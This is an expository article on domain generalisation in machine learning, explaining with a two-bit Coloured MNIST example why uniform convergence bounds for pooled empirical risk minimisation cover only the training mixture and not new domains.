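# Training on pooled domains: why uniform convergence does not guarantee performance on new domains, and which guarantees can

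## Training on several domains: definitions and an example

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on new sources. The sources, or domains, can be hospitals, cameras, countries or the users of a website. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets from real applications where the source of the data matters. One holds 455,954 images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to spot tumours in slides from a hospital outside the training set. Another holds 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, and models are tested on photographs from traps not used in training. A third pairs satellite images of 23 countries with measures of wealth.

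Accuracy can drop severely on a new source. *Domain Generalization*, a survey of the field by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), describes an early experiment by Torralba and Efros on recognising people in pictures. Their classifier, trained on the image collection Caltech101, had 99.6% accuracy on that collection and 11.8% on another, LabelMe.

The usual and simplest way to train on several sources is to pool all the data, ignore which source each example came from, and choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the pooled data. Textbook theory supports this method only for a particular kind of new data, which takes a few definitions to describe.

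### Domains, risk and pooled training

A *domain* is a probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and a label. Papers also use the terms "environment" or "task". For a hospital, a draw from $D$ is a random slide from that hospital with its correct diagnosis. Because $D$ covers inputs and labels jointly, two hospitals' domains may differ in how slides look, due to scanners and stains, or in how often slides with a given appearance are cancerous.

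A *predictor* is a function $h: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ from inputs to labels. A learning algorithm picks its predictor from a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the functions that one neural network can compute as its weights vary.

The *risk* of a predictor on a domain is its expected loss there:

$$R_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting $h(x)$ when the true label is $y$. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the risk under this loss is the error rate. From here on, the loss is 0-1 loss unless the text names another.

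Nobody can compute the risk directly, because nobody knows $D$. What people have is a sample of $n$ examples. *Empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM, puts the average loss on the sample in place of the risk and picks the predictor that makes it smallest:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_j), y_j)$$

Now suppose there are $m$ training domains $D_1, \dots, D_m$, with $n_i$ examples from the $i$-th and $n$ examples in all. *Pooled ERM* is the same procedure on the merged data:

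$$\hat{h}_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell(h(x_{ij}), y_{ij})$$

The index $i$ has no effect here, so shuffling the examples across domains does not change the answer. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object to ignoring domains in this way. Their example is MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling made the two sets more alike, but it also discarded the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

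Merged data are, in effect, a sample from the *training mixture*, the weighted average of the training domains:

$$D_{\text{mix}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i D_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{n}$$

We draw from the mixture by picking domain $i$ with probability $w_i$ and then drawing an example from it. Expectations are linear, so the mixture risk is the average of the domain risks, weighted by $w_i$: $R_{\text{mix}}(h) = \sum_i w_i R_{D_i}(h)$. A hospital that supplies 2% of the slides can therefore add at most two percentage points to the mixture risk, even if the predictor gets all of that hospital's slides wrong.

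Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. With pooled data, that means new slides from the same hospitals in the same proportions. Koh and colleagues also study subpopulation shift, where the test domains are the same as in training and only their proportions change. In domain adaptation, the developers know which new hospital they are preparing for and have its slides, without diagnoses, during training. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, distinguish this from domain generalisation, where the developers have no data from the new hospital during training and may not even know which hospital it will be. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that without data from the test domain, one has to assume that some statistical regularity carries over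 from the training domains, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott first posed the problem in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). In their example, each domain is a patient. An expert has labelled the blood cells of past patients, and the task is to sort a new patient's unlabelled cells. Muandet and colleagues later named the problem "domain generalization" in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013).

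### What counts as doing well on a new domain

The claim that a predictor "generalises to new domains" can mean at least three things, and proving one often does not prove another.

They may mean that its *average risk* is low. An average over domains needs a probability distribution from which the domains themselves come, a *meta-distribution* $Q$. One can picture it as a lottery over all the hospitals in a country. The requirement is then that

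$$\mathbb{E}_{D \sim Q}\big[R_D(h)\big]$$

be small. Or they may mean that the risk is low on *nearly all domains*. For a tolerated error rate $\tau$ and a small fraction $\gamma$ of permitted failures, this says

$$\Pr_{D \sim Q}\big[R_D(h) \le \tau\big] \ge 1 - \gamma$$

Or they may mean that the risk is low on the *worst domain* of a stated set $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\max_{D \in \mathcal{G}} R_D(h) \le \tau$$

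This last requirement involves no lottery, but somebody has to say what is in $\mathcal{G}$.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 25% could come from a predictor that makes no errors on three quarters of the domains and is always wrong on the rest. With forty equally likely hospitals, such a predictor is perfect at thirty and wrong about every slide at the other ten. A second predictor with a 25% error rate at every hospital has the same average. If the hospitals can tolerate a 30% error rate, the second predictor is acceptable at all forty, while the first is acceptable at only thirty.

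Meeting one criterion gives some guarantee on the other. By Markov's inequality, the share of domains with risk above $\tau$ is at most the average risk divided by $\tau$. If the average risk is 1% and the tolerance is 30%, at most about 3% of domains can exceed the tolerance. If the average is 25%, up to 83% can, so the bound is almost uninformative. The distinction between the criteria therefore matters little for almost perfect predictors but a great deal at the mediocre error rates that are common on hard problems. In the other direction, a predictor that makes at most 30% errors on 95% of domains has an average error of at most 33.5%, even if it fails totally on the remaining 5%.

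The worst-case criterion depends on the set of domains it covers. Arjovsky and colleagues begin with all possible conditions, "both observable and hypothetical", including an environment in which someone has switched off the Sun. They later have to narrow this set. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that the worst-case problem cannot be solved with data from only some of the domains unless one restricts how domains may differ.

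Eastwood and colleagues aim for predictors that perform well on nearly all domains, rather than on average or in the worst case. A good average can hide poor performance on a large group of domains, while preparing for the worst case tends to produce predictors that are overly cautious because they guard against unlikely events. The required share of successful domains is adjustable, and setting it to 100% gives a worst-case requirement, except on domains that have probability zero. No theorem determines which criterion to use. Theirs seems sensible where an occasional failed domain is tolerable, but a regulator who answers for each hospital separately might still want the worst-case criterion.

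### A two-bit example

The example used throughout is a simplified version of Coloured MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 25%, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

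A neural network trained by pooled ERM had 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain, far worse than guessing. A network trained on grey images instead had 73.5% accuracy in the training domains and 73.0% in the test domain.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two bits, so the calculations can be done by hand. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The *shape* bit, which stands for the digit, agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. The *colour* bit agrees with the label 90% of the time in training domain 1, 80% in training domain 2 and 10% in the test domain. Given the label, shape and colour are independent, so within a domain, colour is equally likely to be misleading whether or not shape is. The two training domains supply equal amounts of data, so each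 has weight one half in the mixture.

There are four possible inputs (two shapes times two colours) and a predictor assigns one of two labels to each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. Two of them matter most. The shape rule answers with the shape bit and ignores colour, and the colour rule does the reverse. Their error rates are:

| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Training mixture | Test domain |
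|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Colour | 10% | 20% | 15% | 90% |

With plenty of data, pooled ERM picks the colour rule, which is right on 85% of the mixture. None of the other fifteen rules does better. Colour and shape are both right in 63.75% of cases and both wrong in 3.75%, so when they agree, the best prediction is the label they both indicate. When they disagree, the best prediction follows colour, because only colour is right in 21.25% of all cases and only shape is right in 11.25%. The colour rule makes the best prediction in both situations. Its errors are the 11.25% of cases where only shape is right and the 3.75% where both are wrong, which add up to 15%.

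Kamath and colleagues get the same result with squared loss, where the predictor returns a number whose sign is the answer. The best predictor's output has magnitude 0.89 when the bits agree and 0.31 when they conflict. The smaller magnitude means lower confidence, but the sign follows colour in both cases.

These figures also account for most of the real network's results. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is a little above 85%, the most any rule can reach on fresh data from the mixture, presumably because it had memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test-domain accuracy of 17.1% is a little above the colour rule's 10%, which fits Arjovsky and colleagues' interpretation that the network relied mainly on colour.

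The colour rule is the best rule for the mixture and for each training domain alone, so the optimisation has not failed and more data would not help. Someone who tested the rule on held-out examples would find error rates of about 10% in domain 1 and 20% in domain 2, and would have good reason to be satisfied. The only sign of a problem is that colour is less reliable in domain 2 than in domain 1, and pooling the domains averages out this difference.

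Which rule is better for new domains depends on the criterion. Suppose new domains are drawn at random, with probability $p$ of drawing the test domain and equal probabilities of drawing each of the two training domains. The colour rule's average risk is then $15\% + 75\% \times p$, which is below the shape rule's 25% when $p$ is less than 2/15, or about 13%. At $p = 10\%$, the colour rule has the lower average risk, 22.5% against 25%. If the criterion at this $p$ is instead at most 30% errors on at least 95% of domains, only the shape rule meets it, since the colour rule fails on a tenth of them. If the criterion is at most 20% errors on at least 90% of domains, only the colour rule meets it. On the worst of the three domains, the shape rule is better, with 25% errors against 90%.

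In the test domain, a rule that answers with the opposite of the colour would do better than the shape rule, with an error rate of 10%. But it would be wrong 85% of the time on the training mixture, so no reasonable procedure would choose it from the training data. The shape rule keeps its 25% error rate in the test domain only because the example stipulates that shape is related to the label in the same way in every domain. Data from the first two domains can't guarantee this, so a learner needs a further assumption to justify expecting low error in the third.

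## What uniform convergence proves about pooled training

Pooled ERM chooses a predictor by its training error, so a guarantee for it must connect training error with risk. The usual connection is *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability, training error is close to risk for every predictor in the class at once. The proof is easiest to follow when all $n$ examples come independently from a single distribution $D$. Below, $\hat{R}(h)$ is the training error of $h$, the share of the $n$ examples that $h$ gets wrong.

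### From one predictor to a finite class

Suppose someone fixes a predictor $h$ before collecting any data. Each example is then like the toss of a coin that comes up "error" with probability $R_D(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of errors can stray from that probability:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{R}(h) - R_D(h)| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 20,000 examples, the chance of a discrepancy of one percentage point or more is at most 3.7%. The inequality holds for any $D$, provided the examples are independent and the loss is bounded.

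However, ERM chooses its predictor after seeing the sample, so this argument can fail. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give an example where inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is $-1$ below one half and $+1$ above it. One possible predictor stores the labels of all training points and answers $+1$ everywhere else. It makes no training errors, yet it is wrong on half of all new inputs. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any such function fixed before the sample is drawn, but here the learner uses the sample to pick a function for which that sample is misleading.

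The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever there are many candidate rules. If 1,000 rules each guess at random on ten examples with two possible labels, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%.

For a finite class, the remedy is to add up the failure probabilities. Each predictor has its own set of unlucky samples, and the probability that the sample is unlucky for at least one predictor is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This is the union bound:

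$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{R}(h) - R_D(h)| \ge \varepsilon \text{ for some } h \in \mathcal{H}\,\big] \le 2|\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class has a training error within $\varepsilon$ of its risk, so the bound holds however the algorithm chooses among them. $\varepsilon$ depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. With 20,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.96 percentage points for one predictor, 1.27 for sixteen and 2.1 for a million.

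### Infinite classes

Most classes of predictors that people use are infinite. For example, a plane contains infinitely many straight lines, so the union bound over them is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the distinct ways predictors can label a finite set of inputs.

Their proof, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf go through step by step, uses an imaginary second sample of the same size, the "ghost sample". If a predictor's training error is far from its risk, it is probably also far from its error on the ghost sample. Comparing the two samples involves only the predictor's answers on $2n$ inputs, and two predictors that give the same answers there count as one. Let $N_{\mathcal{H}}(n)$ be the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any $n$ inputs. A union bound over labellings then gives

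$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} |\hat{R}(h) - R_D(h)| > \varepsilon\Big] \le 4\,N_{\mathcal{H}}(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$$

With two labels, $N_{\mathcal{H}}(2n)$ can be as large as $2^{2n}$, which grows faster than the exponential factor shrinks. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs on which the class can still produce every labelling:

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) = \max\{n : N_{\mathcal{H}}(n) = 2^n\}$$

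Straight lines can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The sixteen rules of the two-bit example have VC dimension 4, because they include every labelling of the four possible inputs. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to VC dimension. For example, the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one adjustable parameter but infinite VC dimension (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*).

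If the VC dimension is a finite number $d$, then $N_{\mathcal{H}}(n)$ is at most $(en/d)^d$ once $n \ge d$. The exponential factor decays faster than this polynomial in $n$ grows, so the deviation tends to zero. Finite VC dimension is also necessary for the risk of the empirical minimiser to tend to the best risk in the class for every distribution.

This generality makes the bound looser. For the sixteen rules, with 20,000 examples and 95% confidence, the inequality above gives a deviation of 5.3 points, about four times what the plain union bound gives.

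A second measure, *Rademacher complexity*, takes account of the inputs that actually occur. Toss a fair coin for each input to get a random label $\sigma_j$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the predictor that matches these labels best, and average over the tosses and the inputs:

$$\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma_j h(x_j)\right]$$

A single predictor has complexity 0, since it matches random labels only half the time on average. A class that can fit any labelling of the sample has complexity 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

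$$R_D(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ (*Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, 2021), and it is often much smaller.

### The guarantee for pooled training

Pooled data do not come from a single distribution. If a developer collects $n_i$ slides from hospital $i$, the slides may be independent of one another, but slides from different hospitals follow different distributions. The argument still works. Hoeffding's inequality requires independence, and the examples need not be identically distributed. It then compares the training error with the average of the examples' expected losses, which is

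$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}(h)\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{n} R_{D_i}(h) = R_{\text{mix}}(h)$$

The union bound doesn't depend on where the examples come from. In the ghost-sample argument, each real example is paired with a ghost example from the same domain, so swapping the two leaves all probabilities unchanged. Pooled training error is therefore uniformly close to the mixture risk.

Now let $\hat{h}$ be the predictor that pooled ERM picks and $h^*$ the one in the class with the lowest mixture risk. If every training error is within $\varepsilon$ of the mixture risk, then

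$$R_{\text{mix}}(\hat{h}) \;\le\; \hat{R}(\hat{h}) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat{R}(h^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; R_{\text{mix}}(h^*) + 2\varepsilon$$

The middle inequality holds because $\hat{h}$ has the lowest training error in the class. The outer two follow from the uniform bound, applied once to $\hat{h}$ and once to $h^*$. So pooled ERM comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the best predictor in the class on the mixture, however much the domains differ from one another.

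What counts for $\varepsilon$ is the total amount of data. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, find that for typical classes the complexity term of a pooled sample shrinks with the square root of the total number of examples. By that measure, 100 slides from each of fifty hospitals are worth as much as 5,000 slides from one. (Their bound for new domains has a further term that only more domains can reduce.)

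The independence assumption is easy to violate. A camera trap may take ten nearly identical photographs of the same animal within seconds. If 20,000 photographs consist of such bursts, they carry about as much information as 2,000 independent ones, and the deviation for sixteen rules rises from 1.27 points to about 4.

In the two-bit example, suppose each training domain supplies 10,000 independent examples. With 95% confidence, each of the sixteen rules has a training error within about 1.3 percentage points of its mixture risk, so pooled ERM picks a rule within about 2.5 points of the best one. The colour rule is best, with a mixture risk of 15%. Two rules tie for second at 20%, one that answers $+1$ if either bit is $+1$ and one that answers $+1$ only if both are. That gap is larger than 2.5 points, so pooled ERM picks the colour rule.

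The probability of choosing a different rule is actually far below 5%. Another rule would be chosen only if the training errors closed a gap of at least 5 points, which requires at least one rule's training error to be off by 2.5 points or more. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most $32e^{-25}$, about one in two billion. About 5,200 examples would be enough for 95% confidence.

The guarantee also says something about each training domain separately. The mixture risk is a weighted sum of risks, none of them negative, so no single term can exceed the total:

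$$R_{D_i}(h) \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}}(h)}{w_i}$$

With $m$ domains of equal size, the risk on any one of them is at most $m$ times the average. For the colour rule, this bounds the risk in each training domain at 30%, while the actual risks are 10% and 20%. With five equal hospitals and an average risk of 1%, no hospital's risk can exceed 5%. If the average is 20%, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

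The limit applies to the risk itself, so a predictor may still be much worse for one hospital than the best predictor for that hospital alone. If colour always indicates the wrong label at one small hospital, the colour rule gets every slide there wrong, while the reversed rule would get them all right. A developer who kept a record of each slide's hospital would notice this by computing the training error for each hospital separately. Some training methods control the risk on every training domain directly.

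### Large neural networks

Many machine-learning researchers would object that the theory above has little to do with modern practice. For large neural networks, the bound is often *vacuous*, meaning that it allows training error and risk to differ by 100 percentage points or more, even on the distribution that supplied the training data.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the class is finite, with about $2^{53\text{ million}}$ members. The finite-class formula then gives a deviation of about 1,900 percentage points, although the largest possible deviation is 100.

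Perhaps training only ever reaches a small, simple part of this enormous class, in which case a bound for that part might be informative. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing every training label with a random one, while keeping the images, network and training settings the same. With the true labels and no regularisation (nothing added to discourage complicated solutions), the network had 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. With random labels, training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the level of guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

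The difference between training and test accuracy was about 14 points with the true labels and 90 with random labels. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity depend on the class and the inputs but not on the labels, so a bound built on them has the same value in both cases. To be valid for random labels, the bound has to allow a difference of 90 points, so it can't show that the difference with true labels is only 14. The same conclusion follows from the definition of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class fits random labels. These networks fit them perfectly, so their complexity is close to 1.

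The result also rules out the simplest version of the idea that training stays within a small part of the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that, if it did, the random labels would have produced a high training error. Regularisation doesn't explain the network's test accuracy either. Two common methods, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, together raised it only from 85.75% to 89.05%. With the weight penalty on, this network still fitted random labels, although another network, AlexNet, did not.

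Label noise alone can keep a network's training error and risk apart, however much data there is. If the network fits its noisy training data perfectly, its training error is zero, but its risk is at least that of the best possible predictor, which is above zero. On the coloured digits, no rule can get below 15% error on the mixture, so a network that memorised every training label would have a gap of at least 15 points.

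### The construction of Nagarajan and Kolter

After 2016, many theorists looked for bounds that depend on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. A network trained on real labels might have smaller weights than one trained on random labels, and so have a better bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked several such bounds on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. As the number of examples $n$ grew, test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. This happened when the network updated its weights after each example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

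They then built a problem in which no choice of class can help. The signal part of each input is $2y\mathbf{u}$, where $y$ is the label and $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The noise part is $D$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance $32/D$, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds $y\mathbf{x}$ to the weights for every training example $(\mathbf{x}, y)$. The signal weights become $2n\mathbf{u}$, and the noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

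The classifier's score on an input, counted as positive when it favours the correct label, is the sum of a signal term and a noise term. The signal term is always $2n\mathbf{u} \cdot 2\mathbf{u} = 4$. The noise term depends on the input:

| Input | Signal term | Noise term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | correct |
| Training example | 4 | about +32 | correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | wrong |

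The noise in a new example is independent of the noise stored in the weights, so their dot product is small. With $D = 1{,}000n$, it is typically about 1 in size and very rarely outweighs the signal. A training example's own noise vector is part of the weights, so it contributes its squared length, about 32. Reversing the noise makes that contribution count against the correct answer.

The classifier therefore has almost no risk, but it misclassifies every example in a data set made by reversing the noise in its training set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this data set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of all data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every predictor. If $\delta$ is at most one quarter, then for at least half of all data sets, neither the data set nor its reversed version is excluded. The bound must then cover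 a classifier with a risk near zero and an error of 100% on a data set that is not excluded, so it must be close to 100 points.

The class here contains only classifiers that this training procedure produces, and nearly all of them have tiny risk, so choosing a smaller class cannot make the bound informative.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an ordinary two-layer network. The data lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 for one label and 1.1 for the other. The researchers moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, while its error on new data kept falling as the training set grew.

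None of this contradicts the theorem that ERM needs a finite VC dimension. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem is about success on every distribution, whereas an explanation of deep learning concerns particular algorithms on particular distributions. The construction applies only to two-sided bounds, which also forbid a training error far above the risk, and it does not cover training with explicit regularisation. A purely one-sided bound might avoid the problem, though Nagarajan and Kolter show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one-sided form, do not avoid it in their examples.

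### Replies and the later debate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned predictor and apply it to a stand-in instead. For example, in linear regression with more features than examples, the stand-in is the predictor that the same procedure would have learned from labels without noise. Uniform convergence bounds the gap between the stand-in's training error and its risk, and a separate calculation bounds how much the learned predictor differs from the stand-in. Uniform convergence therefore remains useful as one part of a proof, but the other part requires knowledge of the algorithm and the data, and is the harder part for large networks on real images.

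A different reply keeps the union bound but divides the failure probability unequally. Before seeing the data, one gives each predictor in a countable class a weight $P(h)$, with the weights summing to at most 1, and allots it a share $P(h)\,\delta$ of the permitted failures. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor then satisfies

$$R_D(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

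In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that bounds of this kind and their PAC-Bayes relatives explain the success of large networks, and that they had been available for decades. If $P$ gives more weight to predictors with short descriptions, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly the size of the compressed network in bits, times $\ln 2$. A huge class then does no harm if the chosen network compresses well.

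With 50,000 examples, the 1.6-million-parameter network must compress to a file of about 4.5 kilobytes or less to bring the square-root term down to 50 points. Uncompressed, it takes up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used extreme compression to obtain the first informative bounds for language models. According to a follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds worked only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text. The follow-up treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a data point, instead of each document, which makes the sample far larger. It gives informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

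Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that a compression bound explains much, because it is tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen weights, which depends on the data. They seem right, since the bound doesn't explain why a compressible network can fit photographs or text. But it can still serve as a certificate without any assumption about compressibility, because anyone can compress a trained network and calculate the bound from the file size.

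Minimising training loss (ERM) can fail when there are more dimensions than examples. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct problems with $n$ examples in $6n$ dimensions where, with probability at least one half, *every* minimiser of the training loss has substantial excess risk, as does every predictor whose training loss is extremely close to the minimum. Other methods, including stochastic gradient descent with suitable settings, can learn the same problems. These problems are specially built and use general convex losses, and in standard classification ERM is close to optimal in the worst case. But they show that a guarantee for a very large model may have to depend on how it was trained as well as on its low training loss.

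Held-out data can bound the risk of a single trained network without settling this dispute. The network is trained before anyone looks at the held-out examples, so it is a fixed predictor and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With 10,000 independent held-out examples from the training mixture, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the mixture risk with 95% confidence, however large the network is.

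This tightens a loose bound, but the bound still doesn't cover new domains, because the held-out examples come from the same hospitals as the training data. In the two-bit example, the bound is already tight, at 1.3 points, and the colour rule it supports still fails in the test domain. A better measure of complexity would only give a more precise figure for the training mixture.

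## Why the guarantee ends at the training mixture

In the two-bit example, pooled ERM finds the rule with the lowest mixture risk, as the theorem guarantees. This is the colour rule. In the test domain, it is the worst of the sixteen rules because its answer on every input is the opposite of the one given by the best rule, the reversed colour rule.

More data makes this outcome more certain. As the training set grows, the chance that pooled ERM picks any other rule tends to zero, so its expected test error approaches 90%, the highest error any of the rules could have.

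The proof is correct, but the test distribution appears in none of its steps. If $T$ is the test domain, the risk there splits into two terms:

$$R_T(\hat{h}) = R_{\text{mix}}(\hat{h}) + \big[R_T(\hat{h}) - R_{\text{mix}}(\hat{h})\big]$$

For the colour rule, this is 90% = 15% + 75%. Uniform convergence controls only the first term. The second depends on how the domains differ, and more training data does not shrink it for a given rule. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, make a similar point about a bound that adds terms for the differences between domains to the training risk. ERM minimises only the training risk, and shortcuts that lower it can increase the other terms.

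### Two worlds with the same training data

A better algorithm could not avoid the problem without a further assumption. Let $U$ be a set of inputs that never occur in any training domain, and consider two possible test domains, $T_0$ and $T_1$. They have the same input distribution and the same labels outside $U$, but each input in $U$ has opposite labels in the two domains.

The training data are the same whichever test domain comes next, so the algorithm outputs the same predictor $h$ in both cases. On every input in $U$, $h$ is right in one test domain and wrong in the other. If $e_0$ and $e_1$ are its error rates on the inputs in $U$, then

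$$e_0 + e_1 = 1$$

and at least one of them is 50% or more. Randomised algorithms do no better on average, because the equation holds for every predictor they might output. So the best guarantee on $U$ that covers both test domains is 50%, which a coin toss also achieves.

A variant of the two-bit example shows this. Suppose shape and colour both match the label perfectly in the two training domains. The two bits then never conflict in training, and $U$ consists of the two inputs where they do. In a test domain where the label follows shape on these inputs, the shape rule is perfect and the colour rule is wrong on both of them. If the label follows colour instead, the reverse is true. A learner could not tell which rule to use even with infinitely many training images.

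Unlabelled inputs from the new domain would not distinguish the two test domains either, since both have the same inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) gives a related result about reweighting, which adjusts the weights of training examples to make their inputs resemble those of the new domain. It describes tasks that look identical in the available data, even though reweighting helps a great deal in one and does severe harm in another.

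In the original two-bit example, all four inputs occur in training, so $U$ is empty. But without an assumption about new domains, even inputs seen in training can have different labels there. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that for any predictor an algorithm outputs, there is a conceivable domain in which every label is the opposite of its prediction, so its error is 100%. This is worse than 50% because the domain is chosen after the predictor.

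Any guarantee for new domains must therefore assume something that links them to the training domains. A pathologist may have good reason to believe that tumour cells look much the same at every hospital, which would be such a link, but that belief comes from biology and not from the pooled slides. Ordinary learning theory also needs an assumption, that new data come from the training mixture. A developer can make this true of held-out data by splitting the slides at random, but nobody can draw a random sample from a hospital that has supplied no slides.

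Even a plausible assumption linking the training domains to new ones can be too weak to guarantee performance. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the same flat boundary separates the two labels in every domain, apart from a constant rate of label noise. If the training examples leave a gap on both sides of the boundary, a slightly tilted boundary keeps every example on the same side. The two boundaries disagree on a wedge of inputs outside the training data, and the two-worlds argument applies there. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in this setting. In linear regression, a similar assumption is enough if there are many sufficiently varied training domains, because numerical labels show how steeply the function rises, which determines its values far from the data, while class labels show only which side of the boundary an example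 is on.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, propose a weaker requirement. They consider every predictor whose error is at most some threshold in all training domains, and require the learner to do about as well in a new domain as the worst of these predictors. They argue that without an assumption linking the training domains to the new one, even complete knowledge of the training domains gives no reason to prefer one of these predictors to another.

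In the two-bit example, four rules meet a threshold of 25%: shape, colour, and the two rules that tied for second place on the mixture. Shape has a test error of 25%, colour 90%, and the other two 57.5% each, so the guarantee is a test error of at most 90%. Lowering the threshold to 20% leaves only colour, the rule with the highest test error. A stricter threshold in the training domains helps only if it excludes the predictors that would fail elsewhere.

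### Misleading features and ties

In the original example, pooled ERM favours rules that use colour because they have lower training risk. In the variant with perfect colours, four rules have no training errors, so pooled ERM does not favour any one of them over the others. If colour matches the label only 10% of the time in the test domain, while shape still matches it perfectly, the four rules have test errors of 0%, 45%, 45% and 90%.

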